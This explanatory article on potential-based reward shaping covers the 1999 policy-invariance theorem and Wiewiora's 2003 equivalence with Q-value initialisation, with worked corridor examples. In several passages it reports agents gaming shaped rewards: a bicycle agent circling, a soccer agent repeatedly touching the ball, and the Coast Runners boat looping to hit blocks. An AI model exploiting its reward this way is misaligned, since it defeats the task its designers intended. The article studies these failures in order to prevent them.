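# Potential-based reward shaping, Wiewiora's 2003 equivalence result, and whether milestone rewards preserve the optimal policy

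## What is reward shaping, and how can an intermediate reward go wrong?

Reward shaping means adding intermediate rewards to a reinforcement-learning task so that a program learns it faster. In reinforcement learning, the program, called the agent, learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. If the only reward comes at the end of a task, the agent may search for a long time before it receives any, so designers also reward partial progress, such as getting closer to the goal or finishing one part of the job. This often works, but it can unintentionally change the task, so that the agent becomes good at collecting intermediate rewards without doing the job itself. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that one family of extra rewards, called potential-based rewards, does not change the task in this way under standard conditions. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value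 Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2003) showed that for a common type of agent, these rewards are equivalent to a choice of starting values.

### A corridor and its values

The usual model of such a task is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each transition, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

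Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates reward shaping with a row of four squares, numbered 1 to 4, leading to a goal, G. The agent starts in square 1 and can move left or right. Every move earns a reward of −1, except the move from square 4 into G, which earns 100. G is a terminal state, so the episode ends there and no further reward follows. If the agent moves left from square 1, it hits a wall and stays where it is, but still receives −1.

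A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The return is the total reward the agent collects, with each step of delay shrinking a reward by the factor γ:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The value of a state under a policy, V(s), is the expected return from that state onward. The Q-value, Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. An optimal policy achieves the highest possible value from every state, and an asterisk marks its values. Watkins and Dayan (1992) point out in *Q-Learning* that a task may have several optimal policies but its optimal Q-values are unique, and that an agent can act optimally using only these values, by picking the action with the highest Q-value in its current state.

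In the corridor the optimal policy is obviously to go right. These are its Q-values, first without discounting and then with γ = 0.9:

| Square | Right (γ = 1) | Left (γ = 1) | Right (γ = 0.9) | Left (γ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97 | 96 | 70.19 | 62.17 |
| 2 | 98 | 96 | 79.1 | 62.17 |
| 3 | 99 | 97 | 89 | 70.19 |
| 4 | 100 | 98 | 100 | 79.1 |

Each entry is the immediate reward plus γ times the highest entry for the square the agent lands in. For example, with γ = 0.9, the entry for moving right from square 3 is −1 + 0.9 × 100 = 89. The agent chooses an action only by comparing entries within a row, so adding 50 to both entries of square 2 would not change its preference there.

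An agent that starts out ignorant of the corridor has to estimate this table from experience. Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989, does so with one rule. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in state s′, the agent changes a single entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The first two terms in the bracket, the reward just received and the discounted value of the action that now seems best, add up to a new estimate of what the previous action is worth. The whole bracket is the error of the old estimate, and the learning rate α sets how much of that error the agent corrects in one update. Watkins and Dayan proved that the estimates converge to the optimal Q-values with probability 1. The proof assumes bounded rewards, a separate table entry for every pair of state and action, learning rates that shrink at a suitable pace, and an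 agent that keeps trying every action in every state forever. The last assumption is demanding, and it doesn't limit how long learning will take.

### Why a reward at the goal is hard to learn from

If the corridor agent starts with a table of zeros, α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, and by luck walks straight to G on its first try, the entry for moving right from square 4 rises to 50. The other three entries for moving right fall to −0.5, because the agent has received only the step penalty from those squares. In square 1, moving left now has the higher value, still zero, even though the agent has just completed a perfect run. Each further perfect run extends the effect of the reward back one square, so the entry for moving right from square 1 becomes positive only on the fourth run, when it reaches about 3.1 against a true value of 70.19.

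The agent also has to find G first. If it chooses left or right at random, it needs 20 moves on average to get from square 1 to G, and in a corridor of 100 squares it needs 10,100. A corridor is also an unusually easy task, since the only possible mistake is to turn round.

Real control problems have many more ways to go wrong. *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* (Danish for "How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"; Randløv, 1998) described an agent that learned to balance a simulated bicycle when its only feedback was a punishment for falling over. The agent could turn the handlebars and shift its weight. It might steer slightly to one side, then the other, then back again, and fall. Because the punishment comes only at the end, the agent can't tell from it which movement caused the fall. This is the problem of credit assignment. In one run, the longest ride in the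 first 151 attempts was 7 metres, and the agents fell about 500 times on average before they learned to balance.

### Paying for progress

Psychologists had the same difficulty with animals. *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, 2015) describes how B. F. Skinner found in the 1930s that he had to reward any movement toward a lever to train a rat to push it. A rat that gets food only for pushing the lever may never happen to push it. Roboticists adopted shaping in the 1990s. In 1994, Maja Mataric interpreted it as designing a richer reward function, and in 1997 Marco Dorigo and Marco Colombetti used it on a real robot, translating an expert's instructions into rewards while the robot worked.

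In the lecture slides *Shaping*, Parr (2024) gives the example of teaching a dog to fetch slippers. The trainer rewards the dog first for going into the closet, then for going near the slippers, then for picking them up, and finally for bringing them. The trainer adjusts the rewards as the dog improves, so a dog that sits in the closet waiting for treats soon stops getting any. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the designer usually sets the extra reward once and keeps it fixed throughout training.

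The task has its own reward R, and the designer adds a shaping reward F, which may depend on the state the agent leaves, the action it takes and the state it enters. The agent learns from R + F, while the states, actions and transition probabilities stay the same. A shaping reward may arrive at every step, such as a small reward for each move to the right. A milestone reward is a bonus for reaching an intermediate point of the task, such as 5 points for entering square 3. Whether the agent can collect that bonus more than once matters a good deal.

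### The bicycle and the soccer player

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent both to balance a bicycle and to drive it to a distant goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for driving toward the goal but did not punish it for driving away. In a passage that Klassen quotes, they report that the agent "drove in circles with a radius of 20–50 meters" around its starting point. Because the goal was far away, each lap took the bicycle 40 to 100 metres closer to it and then the same distance back. The agent was rewarded for the first half of each lap and not punished for the second, so, as Randløv and Alstrøm recognized, their reward function encouraged it to circle.

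Parr's retelling changes the cause of the failure. In it, the extra reward was for balancing, and the agent circled because turning toward the goal risked a fall. A reward could plausibly fail that way too, but the experimenters reported that their progress reward failed because it counted movement in one direction only. The difference matters for the fix, because a balancing reward fails by accumulating for as long as the ride lasts.

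Parr also describes a soccer-playing agent whose natural reward was for scoring goals. Its designers added a reward for getting the ball, and the agent learned to "vibrate" against the ball, touching it repeatedly without ever trying to score. Parr gives no figures, so this is better evidence of how such a reward can fail than of how often it does. But if the reward for a touch is even a hundredth of the reward for a goal, 101 touches yield more reward than a goal, and an agent standing next to the ball can make them quickly.

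Rewarding a soccer program for approaching the ball doesn't always cause this problem. In *Evolving Team Darwin United*, Andre and Teller (1999) bred a team of simulated players by genetic programming, which selects and recombines programs according to a score. The score included thousandths of a point for getting near the ball and hundredths for kicking it, while goals counted in whole points. Andre and Teller also capped both smaller credits within each game, so they could never outweigh a goal. The team finished mid-table at the 1998 RoboCup, the robot soccer championship.

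The problem persisted with newer methods. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reported on an agent that played the boat-racing game Coast Runners. In *Specification gaming* (2020), Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues trace its failure to a shaping reward for hitting green blocks along the track, which changed the optimal policy to going in circles and hitting the same blocks repeatedly without finishing the race.

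### The loop in numbers

The corridor reproduces the bicycle's mistake. Leave the task reward as it is, and pay the agent an extra 3 for each step to the right between the numbered squares. A step right now brings −1 + 3 = 2, and a step left still brings −1. Let the agent walk from square 1 to square 3 and back, two steps forward and two steps back. It collects 2 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 2, and it stands where it started. Without discounting, the possible routes compare as follows:

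| Route from square 1 | Return from the task reward | Return with the extra 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to G | 97 | 106 |
| One loop, then G | 93 | 108 |
| Ten loops, then G | 57 | 126 |
| Loops for ever | falls without limit | grows without limit |

The extra reward has turned the ranking upside down. However many loops the agent makes before going to the goal, one more would pay better. (A policy that fixes one action per square cannot walk this exact loop, because square 2 needs a step right on the way out and a step left on the way home. It can shuttle between two neighbouring squares instead and gain 1 every two steps, which is the same rate.)

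Discounting reduces the problem but does not remove it. From square 4, the agent can step into G for 100 or move back and forth between squares 4 and 3 forever. With γ = 0.99, moving back and forth is worth about 49, so the agent still does best by finishing. With γ = 0.999, it is worth about 499, so the agent does better by never finishing. The best choice switches near γ = 0.995, so a small change in γ can determine whether the same bonus changes the optimal policy.

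In the corridor, the designer could fix the problem by choosing a smaller bonus, since any bonus below 2 per step gives the loop a negative total reward. But that threshold comes from the step penalty, and many tasks have no step penalty. Parr calls this kind of balancing tricky in practice.

Q-learning converges on the policy that is best for the rewards it receives, so if an agent can collect more reward by looping than by finishing the task, Q-learning should find the loop. Wiewiora describes such a learner as distracted: its policy is optimal with the shaping rewards and suboptimal for the original task. More training therefore makes it worse at the original task. Harutyunyan and colleagues demonstrated this on a 20 × 20 grid with the goal in the far corner, no step cost, and a bonus of 1 for every move right or down. Over 100 episodes, averaged across 50 runs, the agent with the bonus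 took longer and longer to reach the goal as it discovered that it could keep collecting the bonus by moving in circles. A similarly direct bonus did much less harm on another task, balancing a pole on a moving cart. A designer could not have told from the bonus alone which outcome to expect.

A designer would benefit from a test to apply to F before training begins. Passing it should guarantee policy invariance, meaning that the task has the same optimal policies with and without the extra rewards. The test should not require knowing the transition probabilities or the best policy, since a designer who knew those would have little need for a learning agent. A penalty of 3 for each step left would fix the corridor example, because the extra rewards around any loop would then sum to zero. The general problem is to determine which additions to the reward leave the optimal policies unchanged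 in every task.

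## Why does a difference of potentials leave the optimal policy unchanged?

In the repaired corridor, the agent gets an extra 3 for each step right between the numbered squares and loses 3 for each step left. Klassen describes these rewards more simply, by numbering the squares 0, 3, 6 and 9 from left to right and giving the agent the change in its number at every move. A state's number is its potential, Φ(s), and it works like height on a hillside. A walker who returns to the starting point has climbed exactly as far as they have descended, and in the same way the extra rewards around any loop add up to zero.

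Discounting spoils the cancellation slightly. With γ = 0.9, a step right from square 1 pays 3, and the step back costs 3, but that cost comes one step later and counts for only 2.7. The agent gains 0.3 per loop. The remedy is to discount the potential of the state the agent enters:

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The step right from square 1 now gives a reward of 0.9 × 3 − 0 = 2.7. The step back still subtracts 2.7 after discounting, so the two steps cancel and the agent no longer gains from them. Shaping rewards of this form are called potential-based.

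### The theorem and its conditions

Ng, Harada and Russell proved that in a Markov decision process with finitely many states, a policy is optimal for R + F if and only if it is optimal for R alone. This holds whatever real numbers Φ assigns to the states.

The theorem needs few other conditions when γ is below 1. Klassen lists two more for the undiscounted case. There must be a terminal state, and every policy must eventually reach it from every state with probability 1. The undiscounted corridor fails the second condition, because an agent that always moves left never reaches G. The examples below therefore use γ = 0.9 unless stated otherwise. Final states also need care, and giving G a potential of 0 is the safe choice.

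The theorem places no condition on the transition probabilities, the task reward or the quality of Φ. The optimal policy stays the same whether the potentials are carefully estimated or chosen at random.

### Adding up the payments along a trajectory

The shorter of the two usual proofs follows the agent through a sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂, … and adds up the shaping rewards. The first three steps contribute

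[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)]

The γΦ(s₁) from the first step cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and γ²Φ(s₂) cancels in the same way. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. After T steps only the two ends remain:

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

As T grows, γᵀ shrinks towards zero. With finitely many states, Φ(s_T) can't grow to make up for it, so the first term disappears. Over an infinite trajectory, then,

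shaped return = task return − Φ(s₀)

Shaping subtracts the starting state's potential from the return of each trajectory. The policy doesn't affect where the agent starts, so every policy's expected return changes by the same amount. The transition probabilities affect how likely each trajectory is but not how much is subtracted for a given start, so a designer can use the theorem without knowing those probabilities.

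We can check this in the corridor. An agent that walks straight to G from square 3, which has potential 6, receives shaping rewards of 2.1 and −9. Their discounted sum is 2.1 − 8.1 = −6. An agent that first steps back to square 2 receives −3.3, 2.4, 2.1 and −9, whose discounted sum is also −6.

A loop can still earn shaping reward, and *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) corrects the misreading that it never can. Suppose the potentials are minus the number of steps to G: −4, −3, −2 and −1. From square 3, a step left and a step back right bring −0.7 and 1.2, a discounted total of 0.38. An agent that repeats this loop forever collects a discounted total of 2. An agent that walks straight to G collects 1.1 and then 1, which is also 2 after discounting. The shaping therefore gives the looping agent no advantage, and that agent misses the 100 points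 at the goal.

The proof depends on the leftover term vanishing. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) points out that it may not vanish if there are infinitely many states and the potential has no upper limit. Suppose the states are 0, 1, 2, …, the agent can stay or advance, and there is no task reward, so all policies are equally good. Let Φ(n) = 1/γⁿ, with γ = 0.9. Every step forward then gives a shaping reward of zero, while staying in state 0 gives −0.1 per step, or a discounted total of −1. The shaping reward is potential-based, but it still makes it better to advance forever than to stay in state 0.

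### The same result from the Bellman equation

The other proof works on the table of Q-values. The rule behind the corridor's table, extended to allow for chance in the transitions, is the Bellman equation:

Q\*(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γ maxₐ′ Q\*(s′, a′) ]

Here E is the average over possible next states s′. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides. Then, inside the average, add γΦ(s′) and take it away again:

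Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ maxₐ′ ( Q\*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′) ) ]

Φ(s′) can go inside the maximum because it is the same for every action a′. The first three terms in the average are now R + F, the reward the shaped agent receives. So the numbers Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s) satisfy the Bellman equation of the shaped task. With γ below 1 that equation has only one solution, and these numbers must be the shaped task's optimal Q-values:

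Q′\*(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s)

Within one state, Φ(s) lowers all the entries equally, so the action with the highest entry stays the same. With potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, the corridor's table changes as follows:

| Square | Φ | Right, task reward | Left, task reward | Right, shaped | Left, shaped | Right minus left, in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 70.19 | 62.17 | 70.19 | 62.17 | 8.02 |
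| 2 | 3 | 79.1 | 62.17 | 76.1 | 59.17 | 16.93 |
| 3 | 6 | 89 | 70.19 | 83 | 64.19 | 18.81 |
| 4 | 9 | 100 | 79.1 | 91 | 70.1 | 20.9 |

The squares nearest the goal lose the most because an agent there is already past the places where shaping rewards progress. From square 4, only the step into G remains, and on that step the potential drops from 9 to 0.

### Every policy shifts by the same amount

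The Bellman proof, as written, deals only with optimal values. The telescoping sum covers any policy, good or bad, because it holds for each trajectory separately. Averaging over the trajectories that a policy π produces from state s, with or without a fixed first action, gives

Q′^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − Φ(s)  and  V′^π(s) = V^π(s) − Φ(s)

Potential-based shaping preserves much more than the optimal policy. If one policy is better than another by 5 points from some state, it is still better by 5 points after shaping. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes more generally that potential-based shaping preserves the ordering of all policies.

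Near-optimal policies therefore stay near-optimal. A policy's shortfall is V\*(s) − V^π(s), and Φ(s) cancels from the difference. A policy within 2 points of the optimum in the shaped task is also within 2 points in the original task. The shortfall as a percentage of the optimal value can change, however. Turning back once from square 4 loses 20.9 points in both tasks, which is 20.9% of the optimal value in the original task and about 23% in the shaped one.

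The same cancellation applies to the advantage of an action, Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s), which measures how much better or worse the action is than the policy's average in that state. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, list this among the effects of potential-based shaping and extend the result to some random policies. One kind picks actions with probabilities that rise exponentially with their optimal advantage. Another maximises reward plus a bonus for unpredictability. Shaping doesn't change the action probabilities of either kind.

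### When the potential is the optimal value

If the potential is Φ(s) = V\*(s), every state in the shaped task has an optimal value of zero. The optimal Q-values become Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s), which is zero for the best action and negative for any worse one.

In the corridor, the potentials are then 70.19, 79.1, 89 and 100. A step right from square 3 now gives a reward of −1 + 0.9 × 100 − 89 = 0, and a step left gives −1 + 0.9 × 79.1 − 89 = −18.81. That penalty is exactly the return the agent loses by turning back, and the agent receives it immediately. Since the best future value is zero everywhere, the agent no longer faces a credit-assignment problem and can take the action with the highest average immediate reward.

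A designer who knew V\* would already have solved the task, but Klassen concludes that a rough estimate of V\* may make a good potential. The 1999 grid-world experiments used estimates based on distance to the goal. The theorem makes such estimates safe in one respect, because an error in Φ cannot change the optimal policy.

### An older result, and a converse

Operations researchers knew something close to this long before anyone applied it to learning agents. Porteus's *Bounds and Transformations for Discounted Finite Markov Decision Chains* (1975) described several ways to convert a decision process into an equivalent one that may be easier to solve. Mahajan's lecture notes *Reward Shaping* (2025) credit Porteus with a result he called the transformation method, which is similar to Ng, Harada and Russell's 1999 theorem, and with further transformations that alter the dynamics. Porteus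 wanted to compute the best policy for a process whose probabilities are already known, while Ng, Harada and Russell wanted to guide an agent that has to discover them.

The 1999 paper also proved a converse, which the course notes *Inverse RL* state precisely. If F is not potential-based, meaning that no function Φ produces it, then there are transition probabilities and a task reward for which no policy that is optimal with F is optimal without it.

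Ng, Harada and Russell write in their abstract that other transformations may produce suboptimal policies "unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP", so the converse doesn't imply that every other bonus does harm wherever a designer uses it.

No potential produces a bonus of 1 for every step right between the numbered squares, because the bonuses for a step right and a step back left would have to cancel, and these don't. The bonus is still harmless in the original corridor, because the step penalty outweighs it on any loop and the goal is worth 100. If we remove the step penalty and make the goal worth 4, the best policy for the task reward is still to go straight to G. But with the bonus, an agent in square 4 can get 4 points by finishing, or about 4.74 by moving back and forth between squares 3 and 4 forever. It does better by never finishing, and the same is true from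 every other square. Whether this bonus is safe therefore depends on the task, which a designer may not know well enough in advance.

### Why nothing else is safe in every task

The proof constructs a task in which F changes the optimal policy. Suppose two actions lead from state s to the same next state s′, but F is larger by Δ for one of them. In the constructed task, the agent chooses between these actions once, nothing afterwards depends on the choice, and the action with the lower shaping reward earns Δ/2 more task reward. That action is better by Δ/2 without F but worse by Δ/2 with it, so adding F changes the optimal policy. An F that preserves the optimal policy in every task therefore cannot depend on the action once s and s′ are fixed.

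The same argument applies to whole routes. Suppose two routes from s collect different discounted totals of F. A task that offers a choice between them, with a suitable task reward on the route with the lower total, will again have different optimal policies with and without F. So if F preserves the optimal policy in every task, its discounted total over an infinite trajectory can depend only on the starting state.

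From there the potential almost writes itself. Call that total −Φ(s). A trajectory that begins with a step from s to s′ collects F(s, s′) and then, one step later, the total belonging to s′. Hence

−Φ(s) = F(s, s′) − γΦ(s′)

and rearranging gives F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Any shaping reward that is safe in every task must have a potential behind it. This version of the argument follows Jenner and colleagues, who compare it with a fact from physics: if the energy needed to move between two points doesn't depend on the path, the force comes from a potential.

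They also give a way to test F without finding Φ. Two different two-step routes with the same start and end states form what they call a diamond. If F is potential-based, both routes must have the same discounted total. For example, the agent can leave square 2 and return to it through either square 3 or square 1. The one-sided bonus of 3 for each step right totals 3 through square 3 but 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 through square 1, so it fails the test. With potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, both routes total −0.57. Passing the test on every diamond proves that F is potential-based if any two steps out of the same state can be extended to form a diamond. Moves among the numbered squares satisfy this condition, but the moves out of square 4 don't all satisfy it, because one leads to G and there is no way back from G.

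### What changes if the designer knows more

The 1999 converse assumes that the designer knows nothing about the dynamics, so any action might lead from any state to any other. Designers rarely know so little. Someone training a robot to cross a grid may not know where the walls are or how often the wheels slip, but they do know that the robot won't jump from one corner to the opposite one. Ruling out such jumps might make more shaping rewards safe.

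Jenner and colleagues show that when we know which transitions are possible, potential-based shaping with a bounded potential is often still the only safe kind of additive reward. They require F to be safe for every task reward and for all dynamics that use only those transitions. Their result holds if the possible transitions have "distinguishing actions", which means that whenever the agent might move from s either to s′ or to s″, there are two different actions, one of which can lead to s′ and the other to s″.

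The corridor satisfies the condition, since left and right always lead to different squares. It is also deterministic, so the list of possible transitions fully determines its dynamics. Even a designer with a perfect map of the corridor must therefore use a potential to guarantee that the optimal policy is unchanged for every task reward. Knowing that the bonus of 1 was harmless required knowing the task rewards too.

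Skalse and colleagues distinguish several kinds of reward change that are allowed when the dynamics are fixed. One is to redistribute reward over the possible next states while keeping the average for each state and action the same. If an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, the designer can add 10 points to one outcome and subtract 10 from the other without changing any Q-value. But this relies on the probabilities being right. If the outcome that gained 10 points actually has a probability of 0.6, the action's value is now 2 points too high.

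Multiplying all rewards by a positive number also leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The 1999 converse still holds because it concerns a fixed shaping reward F that must work for any task reward R. Doubling R amounts to adding F = R, so a different task would need a different F.

The broadest class contains every change that preserves the optimal policies of a particular task. Skalse and colleagues prove that a new reward R₂ has the same optimal policies as the old one exactly when there is a function Ψ such that

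E[ R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′) ] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality for the actions that were optimal before and for no others. Ψ then serves as the optimal value function of the new task. The simplest case is Ψ = 0, which allows a reward of 0 for every optimal action and −1 for every mistake. This keeps the best policy in place but erases the difference between small and large mistakes. In the corridor, walking into the wall costs 8.02 points and turning back from square 4 costs 20.9, while under the new reward each costs 1.

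| Change to the reward | What the designer must know | What it always preserves |
|---|---|---|
| Potential-based shaping | The discount factor | Advantages, the order of all policies, the optimal policies |
| Redistribution over next states | The transition probabilities | All Q-values, and whatever follows from them |
| Positive scaling | Nothing further | The order of all policies, the optimal policies |
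| Any change that meets the condition on Ψ | The transition probabilities and the optimal actions | The optimal policies |

The last row includes the other three, so potential-based shaping is a small part of what is possible in a given task. But the condition on Ψ is hard to use when designing a reward, because checking it requires knowing the optimal actions, which the agent is supposed to find. One reason to prefer changes that preserve the whole order of policies is that practical learning algorithms, as Skalse and colleagues note, often have no guarantee of finding the best one. If the agent ends up with a suboptimal policy, it matters that the reward still ranks the suboptimal policies correctly.

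### What the guarantee leaves out

Potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policy for the original task reward R, even if R is badly chosen. If the corridor's task reward itself included the one-sided bonus of 3, then with γ = 0.999 the best policy from square 4 would be to move back and forth forever. Shaping with any potential Φ subtracts the same Φ(4) from the value of looping and the value of finishing, so looping would remain the best policy. A helpful potential might lead the agent to this policy sooner. Similarly, if the reward that made Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle circle were part of R, potential-based shaping would not correct the circling.

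The theorem also doesn't cover the speed of learning. Suppose an agent in the corridor starts with a table of zeros and a learning rate of 0.5, and tries each action once in square 2. If the potential is V\*, the agent's entry for moving right stays at 0 and its entry for moving left falls to about −8.5, so it already prefers the correct action. If the potential instead points the wrong way, with values of 90, 60, 30 and 0, moving right gives a reward of −34 and moving left gives 20. The entries become −17 and 10, so the agent prefers the wrong action by 27 points.

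The true shaped values for the backward potential are 19.1 for right and 2.17 for left, so the optimal policy is still to go right, as the theorem requires. But the agent has to correct its early estimates, and until it does, it may behave worse than an agent with no shaping. This can happen because the ordering of policies applies to their true values, while an agent in training acts on estimates, which a potential can push in either direction.

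## What did Wiewiora prove in 2003?

Wiewiora's four-page note in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* is about the estimates an agent acts on while it is still learning. It compares two Q-learning agents. One receives potential-based shaping rewards, and the other receives none but starts with the potential added to its Q-values. Given the same experience, both agents change their Q-values by the same amounts, and under the usual rules for choosing actions they behave alike.

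### The two learners

Wiewiora calls the agents L and L′. L can start from any table of Q-values, Q₀(s, a). It learns from the task reward plus the shaping reward F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). L′ learns from the task reward alone, but its table starts at

Q′₀(s, a) = Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s)

L′ adds a state's potential to the initial value of every action in that state. In the corridor with potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, if L starts with a table of zeros, L′ starts with 3 in both entries for square 2 and 6 in both entries for square 3.

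Both agents learn from experiences. An experience is a record of one step: the state s, the action a, the task reward r and the next state s′. Both apply the Q-learning rule to each experience. The errors they correct are

δQ(s, a) = r + F(s, s′) + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

for L, and

δQ′(s, a) = r + γ maxₐ′ Q′(s′, a′) − Q′(s, a)

for L′. The only difference in the rule is the F in L's error, and the only difference in the tables is the Φ in L′'s starting values.

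### Three updates in numbers

Suppose α = 0.5, γ = 0.9 and L's table starts at zero. Both agents move from a state s with potential 2 to a state s′ with potential 4, and the task's reward for the move is zero.

L receives a shaping reward of 0.9 × 4 − 2 = 1.6. All its entries are zero, so its error is also 1.6, and its entry for the move rises to 0.8.

L′ receives no reward, but its entry for the move starts at 2 and its entries for s′ start at 4. Its error is therefore 0 + 0.9 × 4 − 2 = 1.6, and the entry for the move rises from 2 to 2.8.

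L receives the 1.6 as a shaping reward, while for L′ it comes from a mismatch between two of its starting values. Their entries differed by 2 before the update and still differ by 2 afterwards.

The errors continue to match once the tables have begun to change. Let both agents step from s′ back to s, this time for a task reward of 5, and then repeat the original move. Each row shows the entry for the move the agents have just made:

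| Move | Task reward | Error of both agents | L's new entry | L′'s new entry | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s to s′ | 0 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 2.8 | 2 |
| s′ to s | 5 | 3.52 | 1.76 | 5.76 | 4 |
| s to s′ | 0 | 2.384 | 1.992 | 3.992 | 2 |

The gap is always the potential of the state the agents are leaving.

### Theorem 1: the same updates

To prove that this always happens, Wiewiora splits each entry into its starting value and the total change since then, ΔQ:

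Q(s, a) = Q₀(s, a) + ΔQ(s, a)

Q′(s, a) = Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s) + ΔQ′(s, a)

Theorem 1 states that if both agents have had the same sequence of experiences, ΔQ(s, a) equals ΔQ′(s, a) for every state and action. The proof is by induction. The claim holds at the start, and if it holds before an experience, it also holds afterward.

At the start neither table has changed, so ΔQ and ΔQ′ are both zero everywhere. Now suppose that they are equal everywhere after some number of experiences, and that one more arrives. Because the changes so far are equal, we can write ΔQ for both. The error of L′ is then

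δQ′(s, a) = r + γ maxₐ′ [ Q₀(s′, a′) + Φ(s′) + ΔQ(s′, a′) ] − Q₀(s, a) − Φ(s) − ΔQ(s, a)

As in the Bellman proof, Φ(s′) can move out of the maximum because it is the same for every action a′:

δQ′(s, a) = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ maxₐ′ [ Q₀(s′, a′) + ΔQ(s′, a′) ] − Q₀(s, a) − ΔQ(s, a)

Here γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) is the shaping reward F, and Q₀ + ΔQ is L's table, so the right-hand side is L's error, δQ(s, a). Both agents add α times the same number to the same entry, so their total changes are still equal, and the argument applies again to the next experience.

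The Bellman proof dealt with optimal Q-values, while this one applies to the agents' estimates after any number of steps, so Theorem 1 holds even if the agents never converge. The proof uses no transition probabilities, so it holds in any environment and for any sequence of experiences, including one logged by another agent. The learning rate may change from one update to the next, as long as both agents use the same one.

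Theorem 1 also provides another way to prove the 1999 result, at least for Q-learning. L′ receives no shaping reward, so it is an ordinary Q-learning agent with unusual initial Q-values. It converges to the optimal Q-values under the conditions in Watkins and Dayan's proof, and Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, notes that this holds for any initial values. L's Q-values are always Φ(s) lower than those of L′, so L converges to Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s), as the Bellman proof gave for the shaped task.

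### Theorem 2: the same choices

L and L′ could still behave differently after equal updates, because they choose actions using their Q-values, which differ. Whether they do depends on the selection rule. Wiewiora calls a policy advantage-based if the probability of each action depends only on the differences between the Q-values in a state. Wiewiora proves in Theorem 2 that if L and L′ have learned from the same experiences and use the same advantage-based policy, they have identical probabilities for their next action. By Theorem 1, their Q-values in state s differ by Φ(s) for every action, so the differences between actions are the same for both agents.

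Most common selection rules meet the definition. A greedy policy takes the action with the highest entry, and adding 2 to every entry doesn't change which is highest. An ε-greedy policy does the same most of the time but picks an action at random with a small probability ε, which doesn't depend on the Q-values at all. A Boltzmann policy, also called soft-max, gives every action some chance and favours those with higher entries:

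P(a) = exp(Q(s, a)/τ) / Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)/τ)

The temperature τ sets how random the choice is. Adding Φ(s) to all the entries multiplies both the numerator and denominator by exp(Φ(s)/τ), which cancels. For example, suppose s has two actions and the agents have made only the first update above. L's entries are then 0.8 and 0, and L′'s are 2.8 and 2. At a temperature of 1, both agents have about a 69% probability of choosing the action they have already tried.

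The equivalence fails if the agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to its Q-value. L then takes the action it has tried with a probability of 0.8/0.8, or 100%, while L′ takes it with a probability of 2.8/4.8, or about 58%. The equivalence also fails if the agent accepts any action with a Q-value of at least 2, because both actions already meet that threshold for L′ and neither does for L.

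Together, the theorems cover a whole training run. Before L and L′ have any experience, they have the same probabilities for their first action. The environment responds to that action in the same way for both agents, so every possible first experience has the same probability for both. If they have the same first experience, their tables change equally, and they again have the same probabilities for the next action. The same reasoning applies at each later step, so every possible history has the same probability for both agents. Two actual runs can still differ by chance, but they will match action for action if the programs use the same random numbers and break ties in the same way.

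Ng, Harada and Russell's 1999 theorem doesn't require an advantage-based policy, although Devlin and Kudenko (2012) write in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* that its proof also does. The theorem compares policies by their returns, and it holds however the learning agent chooses its actions. Theorem 1 doesn't need the condition either if the agents are assumed to have had the same experiences. The condition ensures that two agents choosing their own actions continue to have the same kind of experience.

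### Equivalent to which agent?

Shaping leaves learning efficiency unchanged if we compare L with L′, but not if we compare L with an agent that has no shaping and starts from the same table as L. The word "equivalent" in the note's title can be misread to mean that shaping has no effect. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) comes close to this misreading when it concludes from the equivalence that shaping doesn't change learning efficiency.

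The corridor shows the difference. Let three agents try each action once in square 2, again with a learning rate of 0.5 and with V\* as the potential:

| Agent | Entry for right | Entry for left | Right minus left |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shaping, starts at zero | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| L: shaping, starts at zero | 0 | −8.5 | 8.5 |
| L′: no shaping, starts at Φ | 79.1 | 70.6 | 8.5 |

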